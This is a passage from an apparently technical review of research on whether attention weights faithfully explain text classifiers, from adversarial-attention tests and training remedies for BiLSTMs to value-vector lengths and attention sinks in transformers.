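The simple network scores higher with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learns itself. On IMDB, it reaches 0.905 with them, slightly above the BiLSTM's own score. Adversarial weights do worse than uniform ones on SST and IMDB. Their SST score of 0.592 is even below the 0.67 that a classifier would get by labelling every sentence positive. On Anemia, however, the adversarial weights work as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset's many positive examples, each with a handful of telling words, and to a somewhat smaller JSD.

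They take the results as evidence that ordinary training puts weight on words that matter for the task, and that the adversarial weights are not equally good alternatives. The first conclusion is well supported. Faithfulness is harder to judge, because the test shows which words are informative for a *different* network. On IMDB, the adversary's own F1 is 0.905, but the word-by-word network reaches only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The adversary's encoder has presumably moved the evidence into the hidden states at other positions, which its weights then select. Those weights could accurately describe how the adversary uses its hidden states and still be useless to a network that receives only the words.

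Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that accurate models with very different attention exist for some tasks, and say this should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from a heatmap. They also found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), which summarises their paper, cautions against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourages researchers to run the tests on their own task.

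### The AtteFa score

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned the trained adversary into a single score. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss, the KL term has no upper limit, so someone has to tune λ to stop it from swamping the predictions. Amini and Kosseim replace it with the JSD and divide both terms by their maximum, which removes the need for λ. After one round of adversarial training, they compute

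AtteFa = min(1, scaled TVD / scaled JSD)

A score near 0 means that the adversary found very different weights that barely changed the predictions. A higher score is supposed to mean that the attention is more faithful.

They tested the score on artificial reviews of 50 to 100 words, in which a few sentiment words determine the label and all the other words are "something". The table shows the original model's F1, the adversary's F1 and the score, with the last two averaged over nine seeds.

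| Dataset | BiLSTM: F1, original → adversary | BiLSTM: AtteFa | Word-by-word: F1, original → adversary | Word-by-word: AtteFa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentiment word | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.98 → 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Ten sentiment words | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 → 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Diabetes | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.67 → 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Anemia | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.19 |
| SST | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.36 |
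| IMDB | 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.88 → 0.16 | 0.38 |
| AG News | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.96 → 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.88 → 0.34 | 0.44 |

Amini and Kosseim conclude that attention is less faithful when the encoder mixes words and when a text contains many informative words. Both conclusions are plausible. With the BiLSTM, the mean JSD was between 0.63 and 0.69 on all six real datasets, so the adversary's weights had little in common with the original's.

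The scores for the word-by-word network are harder to trust, because many of its adversaries failed to reproduce its predictions. In single runs on the artificial data with one sentiment word, F1 was either 0 or 0.66, which happens when a model gives nearly every text the same label. If the classes are balanced and the original model is confident, the probabilities from an adversary whose predictions don't depend on the text differ from the original's by about 0.5 on average. If the adversary's attention weights also differ from the original's as much as possible, its AtteFa is 0.5, the score in the table for ten sentiment words.

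The training evidently missed a much better adversary for those ten-word texts. If the original spreads its weight evenly over the ten sentiment words, an adversary could put all of its weight on one of them, keep the prediction and reach a JSD of 0.53. This would do better on Amini and Kosseim's own loss than ignoring the text, and AtteFa would be close to 0. So although a low AtteFa score shows that a good alternative exists, a high one may only mean that the training failed to find one.

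### Removing the part of the weights that has no effect

A different response is to discard the part of the weights that has no effect on the weighted average of the hidden states. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) splits each set of weights into that part, which cancels out in the sum, and a remainder called efficient attention. Efficient attention also adds up to 1 and produces exactly the same averaged vector as the original weights. Two sets of weights with the same averaged vector always have the same efficient attention, so there is only one candidate for the explanation.

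Suppose each hidden state in the four-word review is a single number equal to its word's score. The original weights (0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3) and the alternative (0.55, 0.05, 0.40, 0) both reduce to about (0.27, 0.32, 0.24, 0.17), which again gives a logit of 0.3. The heatmaps now agree, but most of the contrast between the words is lost. Naim and Asher likewise report that efficient attention tends to be close to uniform, and suggest that this is why uniform weights do so well on some datasets.

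They used Wiegreffe and Pinter's models and data. Replacing the weights with their efficient version hardly changed the predictions, as the mathematics requires. They also report that original and adversarial weights have nearly the same efficient attention, except where the adversary imitates the predictions poorly, as on 20 Newsgroups. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that similarity, because an adversary only has to preserve the output and can change the averaged vector. By one of their other distance measures, the two efficient versions were 0.15 apart on AG News, 0.29 on SST and 0.33 on IMDB, even though the distance between the predictions was below 0.07 on all three.

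For short texts, the method may leave the weights unchanged. If a sentence has 19 tokens and its hidden states are linearly independent, no part of the weights cancels out, so efficient attention is identical to ordinary attention. Jain and Wallace still found very different weights for such sentences, because they kept only the output fixed.

Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but it can be. For three hidden states of −1, 0 and 1 with weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the projection gives 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. Since a share can't be negative, efficient attention can't always serve as a heatmap of shares.

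Their point about redundant evidence, which Serrano and Smith also noticed, is more helpful. Naim and Asher call this redundancy overdetermination and think it may be harmless in text classification. Different weights then give the same prediction because the text contains evidence for it in more than one place.

### Which version of the argument holds

In its strongest form, the argument fails. Each position added α_t s_t to the logit when the model ran, and this remains true however many other weights would have given the same total. A bill of 12 euros could have come from other purchases, but the receipt can still be right about these. (A heatmap is a receipt with the quantities and no prices, which is a separate problem.)

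A narrower version of the argument does hold. For many texts, Jain and Wallace's experiments refute the claim that the model would have given another label if it had attended to other words. People often take a heatmap to imply this, and also that the model gave its label *because* it attended to the dark words. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that no trained model would produce the weights in these experiments, but this doesn't support the claim, which is about what this model's output layer would do with different weights. The claim holds up better where a few words decide the label, as in the positive Diabetes summaries.

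The trained adversaries also support the claim that good predictions don't guarantee attention weights that highlight the words determining the label. The clearest case is Amini and Kosseim's artificial reviews, where the word that determines the label is known because each review has only one sentiment word. The BiLSTM adversary reached an F1 of 0.95, and its weights had a JSD of 0.693 from the original's, which means that the two models gave practically no weight to the same words. At most one of the two heatmaps can highlight the sentiment word, and the other puts its weight on "something", although both models are nearly always right.

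An accurate BiLSTM can therefore have a heatmap that is completely wrong about which words matter. Ordinary training doesn't aim for this, and the word-by-word test suggests that models trained that way usually put weight on useful words. But neither accuracy nor an attention layer establishes that a particular model does this, so the evidence has to come from tests on that model. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) runs such a test on a classifier that attends over the sentences of a legal case. It accepts that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one, then removes the sentences with the highest weights to check whether the predicted statutes change.

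## Training recurrent classifiers so that attention stays tied to the words

A BiLSTM's attention weights can be a poor guide to the words even when they are a good guide to its hidden states, because the encoder spreads each word's information over many positions. Leaving out the encoder avoids this but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. From 2020, several groups instead kept the recurrent encoder and changed the training, hoping that the weight on a hidden state would again be informative about the word at that position.

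### Pushing the hidden states apart

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, noticed that the hidden states of an LSTM are very similar within one text. If all the vectors in a weighted average are nearly the same, the average hardly depends on the weights. They measure the similarity by conicity, the mean cosine between each hidden state and the average hidden state h̄:

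conicity = (1/T) Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄)

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The hidden states (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0) and have a conicity of 0.95. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the conicity is 0.71. For T equally long vectors at right angles to each other, it is 1/√T, so conicity can be much lower for a long text than for a short one. Vectors with random directions have a conicity of 0.25 on SST and 0.02 on Anemia, whereas the LSTM's hidden states have 0.68 and 0.46.

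Mohankumar and colleagues propose two remedies. Their Orthogonal LSTM changes the encoder so that it subtracts from each new hidden state the component along the mean of the earlier ones. Their Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary encoder but adds conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. The table compares both models' accuracy (%) with that of an attention model that processes each word on its own.

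| Dataset | LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Word-by-word | Conicity, LSTM → Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 0.68 → 0.20 |
| IMDB | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 0.69 → 0.08 |
| Amazon | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 87.9 | 0.50 → 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 0.61 → 0.08 |
| Anemia | 88.5 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 0.46 → 0.09 |
| CNN questions | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 0.45 → 0.06 |

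On SST and IMDB, the Diversity LSTM is hardly more accurate than the word-by-word model, which doesn't mix information between words. On Amazon and Diabetes, it keeps most of the ordinary LSTM's advantage over that model. That advantage can only come from context, so the Diversity LSTM's hidden states must still combine information from several words, even though they differ from one another.

With the new models, shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more, and erasing hidden states in order of attention flipped the decision sooner. The shuffling result is close to what the models were trained for, because shuffling matters when the scores s_t differ, and pushing hidden states apart usually makes their scores differ too. But the same conicity can go with equal or different scores. For example, the states (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a conicity of 0.95 regardless of θ. With θ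 = (1, 0), both score 3 and the weights are irrelevant, but with θ = (0, 2), they score 2 and −2 and the weights determine the label.

Two other tests are further from the training objective. In one, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second model to pick a few words that were enough for the classifier to predict well, then added up the attention on those words. Switching from the LSTM to the Diversity LSTM raised this total from 35% to 62% on SST and from 47% to 76% on IMDB. On Amazon the total rose only from 35% to 40%, while the selected words grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so the average attention per selected word fell.

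The other test compares attention with gradient scores for the words using Pearson correlation, which measures how close two sets of scores are to a straight-line relationship and so depends mostly on the largest scores. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) shows how this differs from Kendall's tau, which compares only rankings, with two invented explanations for the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both give "great" by far the highest score but rank the other six words in opposite orders. Kendall's tau is −0.43 and the Pearson correlation is 0.99. Pearson correlation avoids the noise from unimportant words, but one dominant word can hide disagreement about the second and third most important words.

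The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients was higher for the Diversity LSTM on all eight single-text datasets, rising from 0.71 to 0.83 on SST and from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon, but it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. The increases are the best evidence that the training helped at the level of words, because the gradient scores cover every route from a word to the output.

The Diversity LSTM's heatmaps also look more sensible. In Yelp reviews, punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 3.1% of the Diversity LSTM's. Annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmap for 72% of the reviews. But these results concern only how plausible the heatmaps look. If the ordinary LSTM stored a summary of the sentence at the full stop, a large weight there correctly showed which hidden state it used.

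### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

A sentiment label gives the encoder no reason to preserve the identity of each word. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suspected that this was why attention misleads, and tried several ways of making a BiLSTM retain the words. The simplest are to append each word's embedding e_t to its hidden state or to add it to the hidden state, as a residual connection does. A third, called tying, adds a penalty to the loss:

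(δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

The constant δ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty were strong enough to make every h_t equal e_t, the encoder would have no effect. The fourth method hides 15% of the tokens at random and also trains the hidden states to predict the missing words, as in BERT's pre-training. This makes the hidden states keep information about individual words, but it also trains the encoder to use context, because the missing words have to be predicted from their neighbours.

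Tutek and Šnajder tested how much the trained models depended on their attention weights by replacing the weights with uniform or randomly permuted ones. The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) for additive attention, then the drop in F1 with uniform weights and the drop with permuted weights.

| Dataset | Base F1 | Drops | Tying F1 | Drops | Masked-word F1 | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 2.8 / 5.0 | 83.5 | 7.0 / 18.0 | 82.8 | 5.9 / 15.6 |
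| AG News | 95.9 | 2.3 / 3.9 | 95.0 | 3.3 / 14.6 | 95.2 | 1.5 / 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 9.8 / 14.1 | 91.4 | 39.7 / 43.2 | 91.5 | 76.3 / 66.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 10.0 / 13.4 | 87.1 | 56.2 / 43.3 | 87.5 | 22.8 / 26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 21.6 / 22.4 | 91.3 | 31.4 / 27.6 | 89.7 | 35.0 / 37.7 |

Tying lowers F1 by at most 1.2 points here, and on every dataset it makes the predictions depend more on the attention weights. The increase on 20 Newsgroups is partly due to the type of attention. With dot-product attention, the base model already lost 35.2 and 36.8 points there, and tying raised the losses only to 37.0 and 42.8.

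The largest drops in F1 also exaggerate the effect. With tying and uniform weights, F1 on IMDB falls to about 31, below the roughly 67 that a model would get by labeling every review positive. A score that low means the model labels most reviews negative. The uniform average may still separate good reviews from bad ones, but with nearly all of their scores below the threshold for a positive label.

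Tutek and Šnajder explain the base model's small losses by computing the probability that each hidden state would give if it had all the attention weight. In one SST sentence, almost every position, including those of neutral words, gives nearly the same probability as the full model, so it matters little how attention is distributed. Tying keeps the probabilities for neutral words close to 0.5. Across AG News, the average probability per token fell from 0.89 to 0.62 with tying.

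Tutek and Šnajder also estimated the mutual information between hidden states and their own words, which rose from 2.3 to 4.9 on SST with tying. Higher mutual information alone doesn't make the weights matter. Adding the embeddings directly gave a higher value still, 5.1. They say appending the embeddings works about the same as adding them, but appending left the drops on SST and IMDB almost unchanged. A hidden state can contain a copy of its word without the output layer using it, because the state also contains information from the rest of the sentence that the layer can use instead.

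Tutek and Šnajder count fragile predictions in favour of interpretability because fewer alternative weights then give the same result. This addresses Jain and Wallace's objection about alternative weights, but a model can depend heavily on its weights and still use them to select hidden states full of information from other words. They call their methods "by no means" foolproof and ask for tests on texts where people have marked the relevant words. The benefit also seems to shrink in deeper encoders. In a preliminary experiment on IMDB with tying, switching to uniform weights lowered the score by 56.2 points with one BiLSTM layer but only 7.6 with three.

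### Scaling the weights by a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras leave the encoder alone and add a number for each word to the weighted sum:

h_α = Σ_t α_t u_w h_t, where w is the word at position t

The score u_w is the same wherever the word occurs, as in a simple model that adds up word scores. In the simplest version, Lin-TaSc, the model learns one number per vocabulary word and multiplies it by the sum of the entries in the word's embedding. F1 changed little. For a BiLSTM with additive attention, it rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on SST and fell from 0.89 to 0.88 on IMDB.

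The table shows their deletion results for additive attention without and with Lin-TaSc, averaged over five datasets and five encoders. They deleted words from the text itself, as in their earlier comparison of encoders.

| Order of deletion | Decisions flipped by the first word (%) | Fraction deleted before a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8.4 → 7.3 | 0.44 → 0.39 |
| Gradient | 8.2 → 10.2 | 0.36 → 0.21 |
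| Product | 11.7 → 14.0 | 0.32 → 0.17 |

For attention alone, the top word became a slightly worse guide, and the improvement in the second test was small. This may be because a position now contributes α_t u_w s_t to the logit, so a heatmap of α_t leaves out two factors instead of one. The gradient with respect to α_t includes both factors, and rankings that use it improve most. The method produces the more faithful explanations described in the paper's title when attention is combined with its gradient, but hardly improves the ordinary heatmap.

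Part of the gain may also come from the change in the model rather than from a better explanation. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that word omission and two gradient-based methods also usually needed fewer deletions to flip a decision when the model had word scores. The new model's decisions may therefore be easier to flip. In their main comparison, the product order beats these methods in 40 of 50 cases, but they applied the product to models with word scores and the other methods to models without them.

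### Training against disturbed attention

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, use adversarial training, which makes a model practise on the small disturbances that hurt it most. At each training step, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the attention scores, before the softmax, and shift the scores by

r = ε g / ‖g‖

where ε sets the size of the shift. The model then has to predict the correct label from both the original and the shifted scores. A second version, Attention iAT, builds the shift from the differences between the scores within a text, which tends to sharpen the contrast between words. As a control, they also trained models with random shifts. Each cell gives F1, followed by the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients.

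| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random shifts | Attention iAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 79.3 / 0.65 | 81.9 / 0.53 | 82.2 / 0.88 |
| IMDB | 88.8 / 0.79 | 89.8 / 0.63 | 90.2 / 0.86 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 95.1 / 0.89 | 96.1 / 0.88 | 96.6 / 0.90 |
| AG News | 95.3 / 0.82 | 96.1 / 0.79 | 96.2 / 0.89 |

Random noise accounts for most of the improvement in F1 but lowers the correlation, so the higher correlation must come from the choice of shift. It is less clear whether the attention became more faithful. Kitada and Iyatomi think random shifts lower the correlation by smoothing the gradients. If so, a rise in the correlation could also come from a change in the gradients rather than the attention. Their evaluation doesn't include an erasure test, which might show whether it did.

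Their aim is also nearly the opposite of that of Tutek and Šnajder, who wanted predictions to change when the weights do. The two aims can be compatible, since a model might keep its predictions when the weights shift slightly and still fail when they are permuted. But if predictions that change with the weights are evidence of faithfulness, predictions that stay the same can't by themselves be evidence of it too.

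### Weights of exactly zero

Sparse attention restricts the weights instead of the hidden states. Sparsemax replaces the softmax and chooses the weights closest to the scores, provided that they are non-negative and add up to 1. For "what a waste", with scores of 0.5, 0 and 2, the softmax gave weights of 0.16, 0.10 and 0.74, while sparsemax gives 0, 0 and 1. The reader sees only "waste" shaded, and the other two hidden states contribute nothing to the sum.

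The words at those positions can still contribute through the hidden state at "waste". Meister and colleagues found that sparsemax hardly changed how many words influenced each hidden state. With sparsemax, attention agreed slightly less with the words' gradient scores on IMDB, but more on SST. With a variant that has adjustable sparsity, agreement on IMDB tended to fall as the weights became sparser.

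They also write that sparser attention spreads word importance more evenly. The correlations they report have the opposite sign, given their definition of the sparsity setting, so this result is doubtful. Their main finding doesn't depend on it, because importance was spread over many words in all their models, with or without sparse attention.

Another of their experiments suggests why restricting the weights isn't enough. They trained BiLSTMs to use attention weights very different from an original model's. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 90% to 76% when they kept the original parameters, but stayed at 90% when they trained a whole new model. An encoder that learns together with the attention can move information to whichever positions receive weight. Meister and colleagues suspect that requiring sparse attention has the same effect, though they mention a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in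 which sparse attention produced more useful explanations by a different measure.

Researchers have since returned to sparse attention in transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, says this sparsity makes attention patterns interpretable but requires fine-tuning a trained language model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a small sparse-attention transformer that adds two-digit numbers attends first to the digits it has to add and then to any carry. An ordinary transformer gets the same sums right, but its attention is scattered. Researchers can compare these patterns with the known procedure for addition, but sentiment classification has no such procedure.

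### Gains beyond the training objective

Of these methods, the Diversity LSTM has the broadest support, because its attention agreed better with gradient scores for words and usually put more weight on words sufficient for the prediction. With tying, there is strong evidence that predictions depend on the weights but weaker evidence that the weights identify the right words. None of the four groups tested its method on texts where the deciding word is known, such as Amini and Kosseim's artificial reviews.

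There seem to be no independent replications of the main attention results. The closest follow-up is by Jukić and colleagues, two of whom had developed tying. They trained BiLSTMs and DistilBERT models with tying or the conicity penalty, and measured how well four established importance methods agreed. For BiLSTMs on SST, the mean tau rose from 0.50 to 0.67 with the conicity penalty and 0.68 with tying. On IMDB, it rose from 0.47 to 0.52 with the conicity penalty and 0.60 with tying. DistilBERT's agreement on SST rose from 0.15 to 0.33 with tying but didn't change with the conicity penalty. F1 fell by at most three points.

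This supports the idea that less mixing makes a model easier to explain, whichever method is used. But it doesn't test attention weights, and as Jukić and colleagues acknowledge, agreement alone doesn't establish faithfulness. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), which is less closely related, regularised attention in four transformers. Average performance improved on only six to eight of 14 tasks, depending on the model, and predictions didn't reliably become more stable across random seeds.

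All of these remedies also produce a new classifier. Its heatmap may explain its own predictions better, but it can't explain a decision made by a model already in use.

### Selecting words before classifying

A different design removes the unselected words before the final classifier reads the text. Jain, Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute over alternative weights, developed a version of it together in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). They first train a BERT model on full texts and use it only to score the words, for example by its attention from [CLS]. They then keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, and train a separate classifier on these alone.

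Earlier systems trained the selector and the classifier together, which is difficult because ordinary gradients can't pass through the all-or-nothing choice to keep or drop a word. The table compares F1 for individually selected words. The earlier selector is a 2016 design by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, updated to use BERT.

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Selected by attention | Earlier selector |
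|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clinical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The drop in performance ranges from 0.01 on long film reviews to 0.09 on the short sentences in SST, where keeping 20% leaves three or four words. Separate training also gave steadier results. On SST, F1 ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 across random seeds, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the earlier selector.

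When a classifier receives only selected words, no other word can affect its output once the selection is made. This holds however much the classifier mixes the words it receives, and even if the attention used to select them was unfaithful. A heatmap over a BiLSTM's hidden states can't guarantee that a word had no effect on the output, even if the word's weight is exactly zero.

But the guarantee doesn't cover the selector, which has read the whole text. Suppose it kept only a comma from every negative review and only a full stop from every positive one. The classifier could learn to read the label from the punctuation, and the explanation would show the classifier's only input but not the reasons for the label. Training the two parts separately doesn't encourage such a code, but one could still arise. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't readily show why the selector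 chose particular words or how the classifier uses them.

An accurate prediction also doesn't show that the selected words were the decisive ones in the full text. Jain and colleagues asked people to identify the sentiment of film reviews from short passages. People were right for 92% of the reviews when they saw the passages that the method selected, and still right for 84% when they saw random continuous passages of the same length.

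## What the weights of a single transformer head leave out

Combining the weights of BERT-base's 144 heads into one heatmap is difficult, and even a single head's weights leave out half of what that head computes.

### A large weight on a short vector

A head's output at position i is a weighted sum of value vectors, which the model then multiplies by the head's part of an output matrix. Since that multiplication is linear, the model could equally well apply it to each value vector before summing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore write the output as

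output_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x_j is the vector that enters the layer at position j, W_V and b_V turn it into a value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the output matrix. The vector f(x_j) is what the head would output if position j had all the attention weight.

Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.8 and "dull" a weight of 0.2. If f has length 0.1 at [SEP] and length 2 at "dull", the two terms in the sum have lengths 0.08 and 0.4. A heatmap of the weights would shade [SEP] four times as dark as "dull", although "dull" adds a vector five times as long.

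Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in a BERT-base model that was pre-trained but not fine-tuned for classification. They used 992 pairs of consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 122 tokens per pair. As in earlier work, [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas received very large weights, but the weighted vectors at these tokens were generally short. At [SEP], weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely offset each other. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

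Weight and length are therefore almost unrelated for ordinary words. Correcting for length also matters less for these words. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths is 22% of their mean, so a word with twice the weight of another will usually still add the longer vector. The lengths vary more in some heads, and in one head in layer 2 they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The lengths also depend on how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in BERT's training data, with the most common word first, and averaged each token's weight and vector length over all heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with length and 0.06 with weight, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors but don't get noticeably more weight. When special tokens, full stops and commas were excluded, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, which means the weights favour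 rarer words a little. A heatmap of the weights therefore shows little of this difference between common and rare words. A common word with a short vector isn't always unimportant, though, since "not" is very common and can reverse the meaning of a review.

If common words have short vectors, giving them more weight should change little. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of language models that predict the next word. This increased the average weight on such tokens by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens, and predictions in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B stayed about the same. The result is consistent with common words having short vectors, but it is weak evidence because the average weight in LLaMA-3.2-1B rose only from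 0.011 to 0.014, and Dangal and Shakya did not measure vector lengths.

### Attention to [SEP] as a "no-op"

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that [SEP] receives more than half of BERT's attention weight in layers 6 to 10. Their texts were mostly 128 tokens long and contained [SEP] twice, so equal weights would have given the two [SEP] tokens together about 1/64.

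"What Does BERT Look At?" examines whether heads attend to [SEP] because the model collects information about a whole segment there, which other heads could then pick up. If so, the heads should attend broadly over the segment when they compute the new vector at [SEP]. But more than 90% of the weight from [SEP] goes to [SEP] itself and to the other [SEP].

Clark and colleagues preferred the explanation that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero when its function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb for 86.8% of them. When the current word isn't a noun, this head mostly attends to [SEP].

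As a check, they computed how fast BERT's training loss changes with each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where the attention to [SEP] becomes large, these gradients are very small for [SEP]. Short vectors would explain this. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position i, then

∂loss / ∂α_ij = g · f(x_j)

and this is small whenever f(x_j) is short. Clark and colleagues conclude that attending more or less to [SEP] doesn't substantially change BERT's outputs. But the derivative changes one weight and holds the others fixed, which a softmax can't do. In the example above, moving 0.1 of the weight from [SEP] to "dull" would lengthen the vector that "dull" adds from 0.4 to 0.6. The weight on [SEP] works like a volume control. It adds almost nothing to the output itself, but it determines how much weight is left for the words.

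### Attention sinks

Later researchers found the same pattern in most large language models and called the tokens that receive these weights attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink by the mismatch between its large weight and how little it contributes, so a large weight alone doesn't make a token a sink.

In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the sink is usually the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts the heads in which the first token of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the weight on average. If each position spread its weight equally, the first token would receive about 0.07. The table shows the percentage of such heads for ordinary texts and for sequences of random tokens.

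| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 |

The first token receives attention weight even when the text is meaningless, so the weight can't be a measure of that token's relevance. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the value vector at this attention sink is typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary value vector in the same head.

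Gu and colleagues also trained small language models to find out what produces sinks. In one variant, every head could attend to an extra position with a learned key and a value vector fixed at zero. Attention to this position can't add anything to the output, yet the position became a sink in 73% of heads, and the sinks at the first token disappeared. The model predicted text as well as before. In another variant, the weights no longer had to add up to 1, and there were almost no sinks.

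Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks require a sink. The task in the proof is to output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The value matrix can't turn the ordinary tokens into zero vectors, because the model needs their content at the trigger, so the weight must go elsewhere when the output has to be zero. As the error of a one-layer model approaches zero, its weight on the start-of-text token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. A model with several layers needs such a sink in at least one layer and position. If the weights don't have to add up to 1, a model can do the task without a sink.

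Heads in trained models behave similarly. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that activates when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the start token's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest. They argue that attention sinks help by limiting how much a deep model mixes information between tokens. In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of heads give the first token more than 0.8 of the weight on average, compared with 46% in the 8B model.

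Attention to the first token is only approximately a no-op. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) gradually shrank the first token's value vectors to zero in most layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B without changing the attention weights. The model got steadily worse at predicting text, which should not have happened if these vectors did nothing. The first token's vectors point slightly away from those of the other tokens, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone think they cancel out the small contributions of many irrelevant words.

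### What a sink does to a heatmap

If a heatmap includes the sink, it gets the darkest shade and all the words look pale. Leaving out [CLS] and [SEP] and rescaling the other weights fixes this, but hides how little weight the words received. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.98, "dull" 0.015 and "film" 0.005. After rescaling, "dull" has 0.75 and "film" 0.25, and the head seems to concentrate on "dull". With vectors of length 2, the two words together add a vector no longer than 0.04, so the head is practically inactive. The rescaled heatmap would look the same if the head had given [SEP] no weight and were fully active.

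Leaving out special tokens doesn't remove every sink either. *JTCSE* (2025), a paper on sentence embeddings, reports that in deeper layers BERT-like models attend disproportionately to [SEP] or to the punctuation at the end of the sentence. In language models, full stops and line breaks can also be sinks. A high attention weight on such a token may reveal nothing about the token itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that sink tokens have a few extremely large numbers in their vectors. When the model normalises these vectors before attention, they become nearly identical, whichever token they came from.

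Most of this recent work concerns models that generate text, and the studies of BERT mainly used the pre-trained model. Anyone interpreting a fine-tuned classifier's heatmap should therefore measure the lengths of the value vectors in that classifier. This takes little extra computation because the model already computes these vectors.

### Different weights with exactly the same output

Vector lengths can show that a large weight had little effect. Brunner and colleagues' result about free dimensions raises a different problem, that more than one set of weights may produce the same head output. They call weights identifiable if only one set could have produced the output.

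In BERT-base, each head's value vectors have 64 dimensions. By Brunner and colleagues' formula, a text of 128 tokens therefore leaves at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 dimensions in which the weights for one position can change. The table's 128 rows can change independently, so the whole table has at least 8,064 such dimensions.

Changes of this kind don't affect anything the model computes afterwards. The weights in a BERT-base head are normally unique for texts of up to 65 tokens, so the problem affects a typical IMDB review but not a short sentence from SST.

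### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of each row of attention weights that cancels out in the head's weighted sum of value vectors, and call the remainder effective attention. Effective attention gives the same output, but its weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

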